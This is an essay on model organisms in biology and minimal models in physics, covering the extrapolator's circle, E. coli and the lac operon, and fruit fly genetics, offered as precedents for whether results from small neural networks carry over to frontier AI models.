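# Model organisms in biology and minimal models in physics as precedents for deep learning research strategy

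## Stand-ins, targets and the problem of extrapolation

A model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly, the mouse or the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, that biologists study intensively because they expect their findings to hold for other species. The species they most want to learn about is usually our own. The counterpart in physics is the minimal model, a mathematical model that includes only the few features of a material needed to produce a given behaviour. Both are stand-ins, simpler or more accessible systems that researchers study in place of a target, the system they ultimately want to understand.

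Researchers in deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, face the same kind of choice. They can study a small neural network, which is cheap enough to train hundreds of times and simple enough to analyze completely, or a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day. They usually care more about the frontier model, but it costs a great deal to train, its owner often doesn't let outsiders examine its workings, and nobody can inspect it piece by piece. Researchers who choose the small network need a reason to think their results will carry over, and biology and physics are natural places to look for one. Biologists discovered basic mechanisms of heredity in flies, and physicists began their account of heavy atoms with hydrogen, which has a single electron. Both sciences also have a long record of stand-ins that misled people, which is at least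 as useful as the record of successes.

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a simple function of that sum. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A tiny network may have a few hundred parameters, while the largest have hundreds of billions or more. The designer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data, and training then adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss. In the simplest version, if θ is the list of parameters and L the loss, one step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size. Scale means the number of parameters and the amount of training data and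 computation.

Engineers have every number in a finished network and the rule that produced those numbers, but they can rarely explain why the network behaves as it does. Researchers disagree about whether a general explanation exists. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that one is already emerging under the name "learning mechanics", and answers common arguments that fundamental theory is impossible. Even if it is right, a theory worked out on small networks still has to extend to large ones.

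(The word "model" is a nuisance here. Deep learning researchers use it for the trained network itself, so a frontier model is a target. Philosophers of science mostly use it for the stand-in.)

### The extrapolator's circle

Extrapolation means inferring something about the target from results in the stand-in. The philosopher Daniel Steel wrote a book about it, *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In *Comparative process tracing*, a review of the book, Russo (2009) explains that extrapolation is difficult because researchers cannot assume that the two systems are alike. Extrapolating from rats to people, for example, would be straightforward if they were the same in every relevant respect.

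One policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this policy wrongly makes extrapolation look better justified the less anyone knows about the two systems, because they know of fewer differences. Kinship isn't much of a guarantee by itself either. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992) found in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species does so in a second about 75% of the time, and in the same organ only about half the time. Rats and mice are far more closely related to each other than either is to humans.

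A researcher therefore needs evidence that the same mechanism is at work in rats and humans. But to know that the rat's mechanism matches the human one in the relevant way, it seems one must already know the human mechanism, which would make studying the rat unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Some critics of animal experiments conclude from it that animals can suggest hypotheses about people but cannot test them, though Steel thinks there is a way out of the circle.

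His proposed solution is comparative process tracing. The researcher first works out the chain of steps from cause to effect in the stand-in, then compares it with the target only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. Some comparisons are more informative than others. Suppose a cause acts through steps A, B, C and D, and any important difference at A, B or C would show up at D. A match at D is then good evidence that the earlier steps are similar too, even if nobody has observed them in the target. The researcher still has to compare the link from D to the final outcome.

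Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce on crops such as maize and peanuts. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find that effect in mice. People with more exposure have more cancer, but this is only a correlation, and researchers are not allowed to run the experiment that would settle the matter. Trott retraces how they worked out whether people are more like rats or mice in this respect. The body processes the poison in two phases. The first is similar in all three species, though fastest in mice. In the second, mice detoxify the product extremely well, while rats and humans do not. In rat liver, the product binds to DNA at guanine, one of the four bases, and the affected cells have unusually many mutations in which an adenine–thymine pair replaces a guanine–cytosine pair. Researchers saw the same kind of mutation in human cells in a dish.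 They could therefore conclude that the rat is the better stand-in without following the process through to a tumour in a living person.

I think this does break the circle, in the sense that partial knowledge of the target can be enough.

 the price is that the method leans on knowing where differences tend to arise. Toxicologists knew to look at metabolism because it often decides whether a compound causes cancer. A younger science has less of that background to draw on.

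Steel's method also supports only a modest conclusion, since it establishes the direction of an effect but not its size. Russo sets out the theorem behind it. Suppose a substance promotes cancer in rats, and no pathway in the rat has the opposite effect. If at least some people have the same mechanism in working order, the substance promotes cancer in people too. Russo adds that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of causes and effects, so a successful extrapolation of this kind does not by itself establish the mechanism in the target.

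A second pathway can also spoil the inference by cancelling or distorting the effect of the first. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* calls this problem masking. Akira Endo and his collaborators at Sankyo isolated compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins, in 1972. It blocked its target enzyme very well in mammalian cell cultures but barely changed blood cholesterol in rats, so Sankyo effectively dropped it. Endo kept studying the mechanism and found that the rat liver responds by making more of the enzyme, which cancels the drug's effect. Compactin did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. A researcher who compared only the step that the drug blocks would have missed the reason it failed in rats.

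The circle is somewhat different in deep learning. Researchers cannot ethically feed people aflatoxin, but no comparable constraint stops a developer from altering a frontier model's parameters and observing the effects. The obstacles are cost, access and the difficulty of interpreting the measurements. Spot checks on the target should therefore be easier than in medicine, at least for those with access. But this also makes one half of the circle more pressing, because a researcher who can experiment on the target directly has to explain why a stand-in is needed.

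### Specimens and theoretical models

Fruit flies and equations both serve as stand-ins, but only the fly is itself an animal. Levy and Currie argue in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* that the inference from stand-in to target therefore differs between the two.

Their example of a theoretical model comes from fishing. During the First World War fishing in the Adriatic all but stopped, and the marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona found that predatory fish had become proportionately more common. His father-in-law, the mathematician Vito Volterra, built an imaginary sea to explain it. In modern notation, with V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators:

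dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Prey grow at rate r, and predators catch them at a rate set by a. Each captured prey yields b new predators on average, and predators die at rate m. The two populations rise and fall in cycles. Over a full cycle the prey return to their starting number, so their growth rate per head, r − aP, must average zero, where P is the number of predators. The average number of predators is therefore r/a. The same reasoning gives an average of m/(ab) for the prey. If fishing removes both at rate f, the averages become (r − f)/a for predators and (m + f)/(ab) for prey. When fishing stops, the average number of predators rises and the average number of prey falls, as D'Ancona had observed.

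Volterra knew exactly what his model sea contained because he had specified it himself. The model assumed that fish mix at random and that prey multiply without limit when predators are absent, neither of which is true of real fish. He argued explicitly that its result applied to the Adriatic because both shared the feature that mattered, which was that an increase in prey leads to more predators and an increase in predators leads to fewer prey.

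Breeders have changed laboratory fruit flies a good deal since the first ones were taken from the wild, but biologists still treat them as specimens, members of the class they want to learn about. Levy and Currie describe two ways to justify generalising from a specimen. One is circumstantial evidence. When Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out in 1952 how a nerve impulse travels along the giant nerve fibre of a squid, earlier experiments had already shown that sodium and potassium had similar effects in cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans and even algae. This coarse similarity made it reasonable to expect the detailed squid mechanism to hold widely. The other is shared ancestry. If several related species have a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, so that ancestor's other descendants probably have it too. The inference is safest for basic biological machinery, which tends to change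 little as species evolve.

The distinction concerns how the stand-in is used, and an organism can fall on either side. William Ratcliff and colleagues selected yeast for larger size until it formed many-celled clumps, to study how multicellular life could begin. They used the yeast much as Volterra used his equations, and were not generalising to other yeasts.

*Model Organisms as Scientific Representations* disputes this division, defending the view that organisms represent their targets much as other scientific models do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) traces this view to a demand for "local keys", detailed mappings from particular features of the organism to particular features of the target, whose accuracy must be justified case by case. On either account, a stand-in's success on one question is not enough to justify relying on it for the next.

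In deep learning, a small language model trained on ordinary text looks like a specimen because it belongs to the same class as the frontier model, and researchers can ask how typical it is of that class. A network that a theorist has simplified until the mathematics becomes tractable is closer to Volterra's predator-prey model, and researchers have to ask whether it kept the right features. Evidence that answers one of these questions may do little to answer the other.

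### What makes an organism a model organism

Biologists experiment on many species, most of which are not model organisms in the strict sense. In 1929 the Danish physiologist August Krogh gave the usual rule for choosing among them, which is that for many problems there is some animal on which they can be studied most conveniently. The term "model organism" was not in common use even in the late 1980s, as Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) found in *What's so special about model organisms?*. It spread with the genome projects of the 1990s, and the US National Institutes of Health eventually recognised thirteen species as model organisms, a status that came to affect funding.

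Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish between the phenomenon researchers use an organism to study, which they call its "representational target", and how widely researchers expect the results to apply, which they call its "representational scope". (We use "target" in a different sense here.) Early physiologists studied breathing in frogs and expected the results to apply to mammals. The biologist Scott Gilbert studies how turtles form their shells, and it is acceptable if his results apply only to turtles.

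A model organism is used more broadly on both counts. Researchers expect its basic processes to recur across most other organisms, and they want to understand the whole animal or plant, from genes to development to behaviour. This work requires standard strains, so that laboratories in different countries study nearly identical organisms. It also requires stock centres that distribute those strains, shared databases, and a community whose members are expected to contribute to the centres and databases. Ankeny and Leonelli observe that there are "worm people" but no comparable community of "pigeon people".

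Standardising organisms can make it harder to extrapolate from them. *Model Organisms*, the BSPS review of the pair's later book, objects that they do not explain how laboratory artificiality limits what such organisms can reveal about the world outside. If the results hold only for organisms that vary little and for traits that depend little on the environment, they are a poor guide to people, who vary a lot. Levy and Currie describe a related worry that biologists pick species that are easy to keep and breed, and that these species may be unusual. The same worry applies to small networks, which researchers choose because they need little compute and are easy to interpret.

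### Four reasons to trust a stand-in

The precedents from biology and physics offer four main kinds of justification, and they support quite different claims.

Common descent is the reason behind Jacques Monod's dictum that what is true of *E. coli* is true of the elephant. Species resemble one another because they inherited the same machinery. Neural networks have no such ancestry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a difficulty for treating them as model organisms for animal minds. It is less clear that the lack of ancestry is a difficulty for extrapolating from one network to another. Ancestry supports extrapolation because it is a common cause of the traits that relatives share, and networks with similar designs, data and training rules also have common causes, though how many of their traits those causes determine is an empirical question.

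The fly and the worm are especially valuable because researchers share tools for studying them and have described them completely. When thousands of people study the same organism with the same methods, each result makes the next one easier to get, and a full inventory of parts lets researchers rule out explanations. These advantages are a good reason to concentrate on one stand-in, but they give weaker support for extending the findings to other organisms. Biologists have generally relied on common descent for the additional support.

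The hydrogen strategy is to solve a simple case exactly and then correct for what it leaves out. Physicists can solve the equations for an atom with one electron, and they use that solution as the starting point for describing heavier atoms, adding corrections, especially for the repulsion between electrons. Hydrogen doesn't have to resemble iron in every way for this to work, but physicists must know which terms they have omitted and be able to calculate or approximate their effects.

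Universality is the most surprising of the four. Near certain phase transitions, physically different systems obey the same numerical laws, and a drastically simplified model can get those numbers exactly right because most of the details it omits don't affect them. The reason to trust the stand-in is an argument about which details matter, and that trust extends only to the quantities the argument covers.

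## E. coli and the claim that it stands for the elephant

*Escherichia coli* is a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It has no nucleus, tissues or embryo, and its lineage split from the elephant's billions of years ago. In the 1950s and 1960s, many molecular biologists nevertheless thought that common descent could justify extrapolating from *E. coli* to the elephant. If it can, it can also justify extrapolating between many more closely related organisms.

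### From Delft to Paris

Albert Jan Kluyver, professor of microbiology at Delft, brought the elephant into the argument in 1926. Some microbes get energy by fermenting sugar, some by respiring with oxygen, and others by respiring with sulfate or nitrate. In "Unity in Biochemistry", written with Hendrick Donker, Kluyver argued that the same chemistry underlies all these processes, in which cells take hydrogen (or electrons, as chemists would now say) from one molecule and pass it to another. Lane (2015), in *The unseen world*, quotes Kluyver's summary, "From elephant to butyric acid bacterium—it is all the same".

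The evidence then came entirely from metabolism. Eduard Buchner had found in 1897 that juice pressed from yeast ferments sugar without living cells, which allowed chemists to study the individual steps of the process. As Kornberg (1987) recounts, yeast and animal muscle turned out to break down sugar with nearly the same molecules. This was good evidence about how cells obtain energy, but it had no bearing on heredity, because nobody yet knew what genes were made of.

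By 1954, the usual date for Monod's version, biologists knew much more. Oswald Avery and his colleagues had shown that DNA can carry hereditary traits between bacteria, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase had found that a bacterial virus infects with its DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick had proposed the double helix. But nobody deciphered any of the genetic code until 1961, so Monod's claim that anything true of *E. coli* "must also be true of elephants" was partly a prediction.

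Monod may not have coined the phrase about *E. coli* and the elephant. Morange (2015), in *Monod and the spirit of molecular biology*, thinks that someone who attended one of Monod's lectures probably did, and that the phrase goes back to an earlier one by Kluyver. Monod fully accepted it, though, and he and his colleague François Jacob later cited it as an "old axiom" without naming anyone.

### A convenient organism

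In a rich broth *E. coli* can divide every twenty minutes, so one cell can have billions of descendants by the next morning. Jacob's 1965 Nobel lecture, *Genetics of the bacterial cell*, explains that with so many cells, a biologist can set up conditions in which only a rare mutant survives, and so isolate a chosen defect almost at will. A bacterium also normally carries one copy of each gene, so a defect shows at once instead of being masked by a second, working copy.

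The bacteria exchange genes too. In mating, a "male" cell slowly injects its chromosome into a "female", and in any given strain the injection always starts at the same point. Élie Wollman thought of interrupting the process at different times with a kitchen blender. He and Jacob could then work out the order of the genes from the order in which they arrived, and the chromosome turned out to be a closed circle. Mating also let them put a chosen gene into a whole population of cells at a known moment.

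Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, are even simpler. Hershey and Chase used one that is little more than DNA in a protein coat, so they could label the two parts with different radioactive elements and see which entered the cell. Other phages can insert their DNA into the bacterial chromosome and lie dormant for generations.

Jacob adds that a gene's effects are easier to follow in bacteria, because these organisms have no embryonic development or differentiation, the process by which cells with the same genes become muscle, nerve or skin. This made the experiments much cleaner, but it also meant that E. coli lacked one of the main things biologists hoped to explain in animals.

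### The lac operon

In 1940 Monod noticed that bacteria given certain pairs of sugars grow in two bursts with a pause between them, using up one sugar before they start on the other. He then studied in detail how *E. coli* uses lactose, the sugar in milk. The bacterium makes the enzyme β-galactosidase, which splits lactose; a permease, which brings lactose into the cell; and a third protein, whose function was then unknown. It makes all three in large amounts only when an inducer, a compound related to lactose, is present.

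Monod's Nobel lecture, *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions* (1965), describes the results that ruled out the natural assumption that the inducer helped to shape the enzyme. Some compounds that the enzyme could not split were powerful inducers, while others that it split readily did not induce at all. The inducer therefore had to be acting on some other part of the cell.

Some mutants made all three proteins whether or not an inducer was present, because of a defect in a separate gene, called *i*. Jacob, Monod and Arthur Pardee mated bacteria so that working copies of *i* and of *z*, the β-galactosidase gene, entered cells that lacked both. The recipients began making the enzyme at full speed almost immediately, but later stopped unless the experimenters supplied an inducer. *A faith in the coherence of the living world* (Buc, 2015) explains that when the recipient already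 had a working *i* gene, no enzyme appeared at all. The *i* gene therefore had to produce something that shuts down synthesis and takes time to accumulate, which the researchers called the repressor. Monod described the inducer as "inhibiting an inhibitor", because it disables the repressor.

A repressor needs something to act on. Jacob compared the system to a house with two doors, each with its own radio receiver, and two transmitters whose signal keeps the doors shut. If one transmitter breaks, the other still keeps both doors shut, but if a receiver breaks, its door opens while the other stays shut. Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960), in *L'opéron*, looked for the equivalent of broken receivers in bacteria that carried two copies of the lactose region. They found mutations that switched on only the genes on the same piece of DNA and left those on the other piece under normal control.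 The receiver was therefore a stretch of DNA next to the genes, and they named it the operator. An operon is an operator together with the group of genes it controls.

Cells in the mating experiment began making the enzyme quickly, and this led to the discovery of messenger RNA. Biologists generally believed that a gene acts by building up a stock of stable templates, probably in the ribosomes, the particles on which cells assemble proteins. If so, production should have started slowly. Monica Riley, in Pardee's laboratory, tried the reverse experiment by loading the gene with radioactive phosphorus, whose decay gradually destroyed it. The cells lost the ability to make the enzyme, so they had no lasting templates. Jacob and Monod proposed that genes act through a short-lived RNA copy. In June 1960 Jacob, Sydney Brenner and Matthew Meselson found that in infected bacteria the phage's RNA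 attaches to ribosomes made before the infection, which meant that ribosomes were not specific to one protein and that the RNA carried the instructions.

When there is no lactose, the repressor sits on the operator and prevents the cell from copying the three genes into RNA. When lactose arrives, the cell converts a little of it into an inducer, which binds to the repressor and makes it detach from the operator. The cell then copies the genes into one long messenger RNA, which ribosomes translate into three proteins. Jacob and Monod had inferred almost all of this from mutants and rates of synthesis before the repressor was first isolated in 1966.

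### How far Jacob and Monod took it

Jacob and Monod had good reason to generalise within bacteria. A repressor keeps dormant phages dormant, and a similar system controls many of the enzymes that make amino acids, except that the end product activates the repressor instead of disabling it. With Brenner, Jacob extended the idea of regulatory circuits to DNA replication, though there the evidence pointed to a substance that starts replication rather than one that blocks it.

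In 1961 Monod and Jacob drew several hypothetical circuits made of bacterial parts and argued that such circuits could in principle account for any type of differentiation. They also suggested that faults in these circuits could cause cancer.

Some independent support came from maize, in which Barbara McClintock had found pairs of controlling elements. One element acts on the other, which affects nearby genes and changes the colour of the kernels. *Controlling systems and controlling legacies* (Wu, 2024) describes how McClintock translated one of the French papers herself and published a list of parallels between maize and bacteria in 1961. Her maize supported the general logic of regulators and receivers, but not the operon itself. By the late 1960s she was objecting to colleagues who forced the operon onto plants and animals. She argued that cells in different parts of a body do different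 things, so their controls must differ from those of bacteria.

One generalisation failed even within *E. coli*. Buc points out that the cases studied early on all happened to work by repression, and that biologists mistook this coincidence for a rule. Ellis Englesberg's work on arabinose, another sugar, showed that the rule was wrong. If a regulatory gene makes a repressor, deleting it should leave the controlled genes permanently on, but deleting the arabinose regulator left them off, because its product was needed to activate them. Even the lac operon needs an activator for full output. That activator works poorly while glucose is plentiful, which helps to explain the pause that Monod saw in 1940.

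### What the elephant shares

The genetic code is almost the same in *E. coli* and in animals. In 1967 Marshall Nirenberg's laboratory compared *E. coli*, a toad and a guinea pig and found nearly the same code words in all three. By 1978 researchers could insert synthetic genes for the two chains of human insulin into *E. coli* and collect the human protein. The exceptions are small. For example, human mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing compartments, translate one of the usual "stop" signals as an amino acid.

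DNA replication also follows the same basic scheme. Each strand of the double helix serves as the template for a new one, as Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed in *E. coli* in 1958. J. Herbert Taylor had already seen the corresponding pattern in the chromosomes of bean roots. However, the main enzymes that copy DNA in bacteria and in animals do not appear to share an ancestor, so an accurate account of replication in *E. coli* is a poor guide to some of the enzymes an elephant uses.

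Much of core metabolism also carried over, including the main pathway for breaking down sugar, as did messenger RNA and the idea of regulatory genes. Humans have well over a thousand genes whose products bind to particular DNA sequences and turn other genes up or down.

Monod also had success with allostery, in which a molecule binds at one site on a protein and changes its behaviour at another. He and his colleagues developed the idea mainly from bacterial enzymes, and he admitted that it could explain so much that it excluded almost nothing. But Max Perutz had direct evidence from mammalian haemoglobin, in which two labelled points move about 20% closer together when it picks up oxygen. The generalisation from bacteria to mammals therefore rested partly on a measurement in mammals, and there was no such measurement for the circuits for differentiation.

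### Where the bacterium misled

In a typical bacterial gene, the sequence that specifies a protein is continuous. In 1977 two teams, led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts, paired messenger RNA from adenovirus, which infects human cells, with the virus's DNA. Under the electron microscope, they saw loops of DNA that had no matching sequence in the RNA, instead of the continuous match they expected. The infected cell had copied the whole region into RNA and then cut out the unmatched pieces, now called introns. Other researchers soon found introns in rabbit and chicken genes, and most human genes have several.

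Animals also wind their DNA around proteins called histones, forming chromatin. Chemists had known about histones since the nineteenth century, but not how regular the packing was. In 1973 Dean Hewish and Leigh Burgoyne found that an enzyme in rat liver nuclei cuts the DNA into fragments whose lengths are multiples of a single unit, which suggested that something protected the DNA at regular intervals. Electron micrographs then showed chromatin that looked like beads on a string. In the 1980s, Michael Grunstein's laboratory stopped yeast cells from making one of the histones, and some silent genes switched on without their usual signals, which showed that packing alone can keep a gene inactive. The lac genes have no such packing to overcome, which is one reason a model built around a single removable repressor worked so well for them.

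Biologists were also surprised by how far from a gene its controls can lie. The lac operator is right beside the genes it controls. In 1981 Julian Banerji, Sandro Rusconi and Walter Schaffner put a rabbit globin gene into human cells along with a piece of DNA from a monkey virus, and the gene's output rose about two hundredfold. The viral DNA still worked when they moved it more than a thousand bases away, turned it round or put it behind the gene. Such sequences are called enhancers, and animals have many of their own. One that controls limb development lies about a million bases from its gene, roughly a fifth of the length of the *E. coli* chromosome.

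Operons are uncommon in animals. Geneticists usually found the animal genes for a pathway scattered over different chromosomes, and biochemists found that an animal messenger RNA normally specifies one protein. A bacterial ribosome can start at several places along a messenger, whereas an animal ribosome usually starts near the front end and would rarely reach a second gene. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is an exception, with about 15% of its genes in operons. But it cuts the long RNA into separate messengers before translating them, so its operons work differently from bacterial ones and probably evolved independently.

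### One strain and its species

The biophysicist Mark Leake makes the weaker claim that findings in *E. coli* are only sometimes true of other bacteria, let alone elephants. They may not even hold across strains of *E. coli*. Monod did some of his early work on a strain isolated from the gut of his colleague André Lwoff, while the 1960 operon paper used K-12, which came from a patient in California in 1922. K-12 became the standard laboratory strain largely because Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum discovered bacterial mating in it. They were lucky in their choice of strain, since Lederberg later estimated that only about one in twenty would have given a positive result.

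Genome sequencing showed how much E. coli strains can differ. In 2002 Rodney Welch and colleagues compared K-12 with a strain that causes urinary infections and one that causes severe food poisoning. Of all the proteins encoded by the three strains, only 39% occurred in all of them. A later comparison of 61 genomes found nearly 16,000 gene families, of which about 1,000 were present in every genome. A typical strain has around 5,000 genes. Complete knowledge of K-12 would therefore not explain why another E. coli strain causes kidney failure.

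Much of this variety comes from lateral transfer, in which bacteria acquire genes from neighbours rather than from parents. Lane notes that the genes bacteria reliably inherit by descent, mostly those for handling genetic information, make up barely 1% of a bacterial genome. Many of the other genes have a different history from the cells that carry them.

### What common descent can justify

Two species are likely to share an inherited trait if it existed before their lineages split and if changing it afterwards would have been very harmful. The genetic code meets both conditions. A cell that began to read one common code word differently would alter thousands of proteins at once and almost certainly die. Animal enhancers and the packing of DNA into animal chromatin fail the first condition because they took their present form long after the lineages of E. coli and the elephant split.

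Gene regulation often fails the second, and Jacob's lecture contains evidence of this. He describes bacteria in which a deletion had joined the lactose genes to an operon for making purines, which are components of DNA. The cells survived losing the genes in between because they carried a spare copy of the region. The remaining lactose genes still worked, but now purines shut them off. Jacob presented the result as confirmation that the operator determines how genes respond. It also suggests that evolution can easily put an old gene under new control, which was some reason, even in 1965, to expect regulation to vary more than the code.

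The elephant's ancestry is also more mixed than Monod's claim implies. According to Lane, cells with nuclei arose about 1.5 billion years ago, when a bacterium began living inside a member of the archaea, another large group of microbes without nuclei. The elephant's genes for copying and reading DNA mostly resemble archaeal genes, while most of its other genes are closer to bacterial ones. *E. coli* is therefore more closely related to the elephant in its metabolism than in its replication machinery. An argument from common descent can be stronger for some genes than for others, even between the same two species.

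The larger difficulty is that nobody can tell from one species which of its traits are ancient. Messenger RNA and the operon came out of the same experiments on E. coli, and in 1961 both looked fundamental. Common descent gave biologists good reason to look for both in other species, but they had to examine animals to learn that messenger RNA is universal and that operons are rare in animals.

Jacob later put more weight on what changes. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, Jacob (1977) compares natural selection to a tinkerer who makes new things from whatever is lying around, rather than an engineer who designs them from a plan. He argued that a worm differs from a whale less in its chemical constituents than in how they are organised and distributed. On this view, a bacterium can be an excellent guide to the constituents but a poor guide to how they are organised in an animal. Most molecular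 biologists had started to act on something like this view after 1965, when they left *E. coli* for more complex organisms, though Monod never did.

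## Fruit flies and worms: mutant screens and complete descriptions

Bacteria have no embryos, so the molecular biologists who turned to development in the 1960s needed an animal to study. Many chose the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, for which geneticists already had half a century of mutants, maps and breeding techniques. Sydney Brenner, who had helped to discover messenger RNA, preferred to start afresh with a worm a millimetre long. Researchers aimed for completeness with both animals, trying to find every gene that patterns a fly embryo and to follow every cell in a worm.

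### White eyes and the first gene map

According to Kohler (1999), in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, Thomas Hunt Morgan of Columbia University was using flies to test an idea about evolution, that a wild species under intense selection would enter a "mutating period". In the usual story, he instead picked the fly for genetics because it breeds in under two weeks and has hundreds of offspring. Visible mutations turn up perhaps a few times in a hundred thousand flies, and Morgan's experiments were among the few large enough to find them. William Castle at Harvard probably bred enough flies too, but he counted pupae to save time and so missed any mutant adults.

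In 1910 Morgan found a male fruit fly with white eyes instead of red. In *Sex Limited Inheritance in Drosophila*, Morgan (1910) describes mating it with its red-eyed sisters. They produced 1,237 red-eyed offspring and three white-eyed males. He attributed the white-eyed males to further mutation and ignored them. When he bred the red-eyed offspring with one another, he got 2,459 red-eyed females, 1,011 red-eyed males, 782 white-eyed males and no white-eyed females.

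In modern terms, the gene is on the X chromosome. A female has two Xs, while a male has only one, which comes from his mother. The white-eyed male passed his defective copy to all his daughters, but their other X kept their eyes red. Half of their sons then inherited the defective copy with nothing to mask it, whereas every granddaughter got a working copy from her red-eyed father. Morgan checked this in several ways. For example, he mated white-eyed females to red-eyed males, and as predicted, all the daughters had red eyes and all the sons had white eyes. He had doubted that chromosomes carry hereditary factors, and these results changed his mind.

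Genes on the same chromosome are usually inherited together. But when a female makes eggs, her paired chromosomes can swap matching stretches, a process called crossing over. Morgan suggested in 1911 that the farther apart two genes are, the more often a swap will separate them. Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in his laboratory, realized that he could use these frequencies to measure the distances between genes. *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila*, an account of Sturtevant's 1913 paper with the same title, describes how he worked out the order of the genes in one night.

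ROTEL's *Calculating map distances with a dihybrid testcross* gives the counts from one of his crosses. Sturtevant took females with white eyes and miniature wings on one X and the normal versions of both genes on the other. He mated them with white-eyed, miniature-winged males, whose X could not hide anything. Of the offspring, 395 had long wings and red eyes and 382 had miniature wings and white eyes, as in the original combinations. Another 225 had long wings and white eyes, and 247 had miniature wings and red eyes, so a crossover must have separated the two genes. One map unit corresponds to 1% of such recombinant offspring:

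distance = 100 × (225 + 247) / (395 + 382 + 225 + 247) = 100 × 472 / 1,249 ≈ 38 units

Pooling this with other crosses gave 1,643 recombinants among 4,749 flies, or 34.6 units.

If genes lie in a line, the distances between them should also add up. Sturtevant found about 30% recombination between white eyes and vermilion, another eye-colour mutation, and 3% between vermilion and miniature. With vermilion in the middle, white and miniature should be about 33 units apart, close to the measured 34.6. The sums are too high over longer distances. Adding up the intervals between his two outermost genes gave 57.6 units, but only 37.6% of the offspring were recombinant. Sturtevant knew that this was because a second crossover between two genes undoes the effect of the first, so the offspring don't look recombinant.

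### Building a standard fly

Morgan's theory predicted that half of the grandsons would have white eyes, but he counted 1,011 with red eyes and 782 with white, probably because more of the white-eyed flies died before he could count them. More generally, Kohler writes that wild flies carry many hidden lethal mutations and genes that modify the effects of other genes. Kohler also reports that results within the same species varied with where the flies came from, what they were fed and the temperature they were kept at, so critics could reasonably suspect that gene mapping worked only at Columbia.

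Morgan's students first tried correction factors, which did not help much. Standardizing the food, bottles and crossing procedure worked better. The lasting solution came from Calvin Bridges, who spent about a decade combining chromosomes from many stocks and removing the genes that upset the ratios. Laboratories that used his stocks had nearly the same flies as Columbia, so if their results differed, they could look for the cause in the experiment.

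Kohler remarks that Bridges built the aims of Mendelian genetics into the fly itself. I think the reasoning is only partly circular, even though Bridges kept the flies that gave the expected results. Removing a gene that kills some of the offspring brings their ratios closer to the expected ones, but it could not have made the distances between genes add up if genes did not lie in a line.

Standard stocks are useful only if other people have them. The Columbia group mailed mutants free to any qualified researcher, including mutants it had not yet described in print. Kohler reconstructs the etiquette from the letters sent with the flies. Anyone who received flies had to send some back if asked and disclose their planned experiments. Stocks belonged to the whole community, although it was polite to ask before using one that somebody had worked hard to construct. Kohler thinks generosity came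 easily because the flies produced more mutants than any one group could study.

In *Living collections*, Bangham (2019) puts more emphasis on power. In her summary of Kohler's work, a few leading figures used the exchange to divide up the mapping work and keep track of who was working on what. The flies spread, and the stock centre in Bloomington, Indiana, now maintains more than 70,000 stocks. Nobody has a reliable routine method for freezing flies, so people must move them to fresh food, typically every two weeks.

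### Searching for every patterning gene

By the 1970s geneticists knew of several mutations that dramatically changed the fly's body, but they had found most of them by chance. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus, working in Heidelberg, wanted to find all the genes that an embryo needs to form its segments. These genes are hard to collect because an embryo with two defective copies of one of them dies.

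Fly geneticists solved this by keeping each mutation in flies that also had a normal copy of the gene. They used special chromosomes called balancers. A balancer contains inverted stretches that stop it from exchanging genes with its partner, and a visible marker that shows which flies have it. A lethal mutation on the partner chromosome can then pass intact from one generation to the next.

Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus fed male flies a chemical that causes mutations and mated them with females that carried a balancer chromosome. They bred a separate family from each selected offspring, which had its own set of mutations on one chromosome. When brothers and sisters in a family mated, about a quarter of the embryos inherited two copies of the mutated chromosome. If those embryos died, the researchers examined their cuticle (outer skin) under a microscope. A normal larva has a belt of tiny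 hooks on each segment, so missing or reversed segments are easy to see.

*Mutations affecting segment number and polarity in Drosophila* (1980) reported 15 genes that change the pattern of segments when mutated. Mutations in some of the genes deleted a continuous block of segments. Mutations in others removed part of the pattern at intervals of two segments, and mutations in the rest disrupted every segment, often by replacing part of it with a mirror image of what remained. The embryo therefore organises itself on at least three scales: the whole egg, a unit two segments long, and the single segment. Reaching this conclusion did not require knowing what any of the genes did chemically.

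*Developmental genetics with model organisms* (Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard, 2022) reports a total of 600 mutants in 120 genes from the complete set of screens for genes active in the embryo itself. The repeated hits on the same genes make it credible that the list is nearly complete. If every patterning gene were equally easy to mutate, the number of mutants per gene would follow a Poisson distribution, and a gene with an average of λ mutants would escape detection with probability e^(−λ). With an average of five mutants per gene, that is about 0.7%, or roughly one missed gene in 120. Genes differ a good deal in how easily they mutate, so the true number of missed genes must be higher. But if every batch of mutants had kept revealing new genes, there would have been far fewer repeats.

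The list was also surprisingly short. Flies need about 5,000 genes to survive, and only a small fraction of these have a specific role in the larval pattern.

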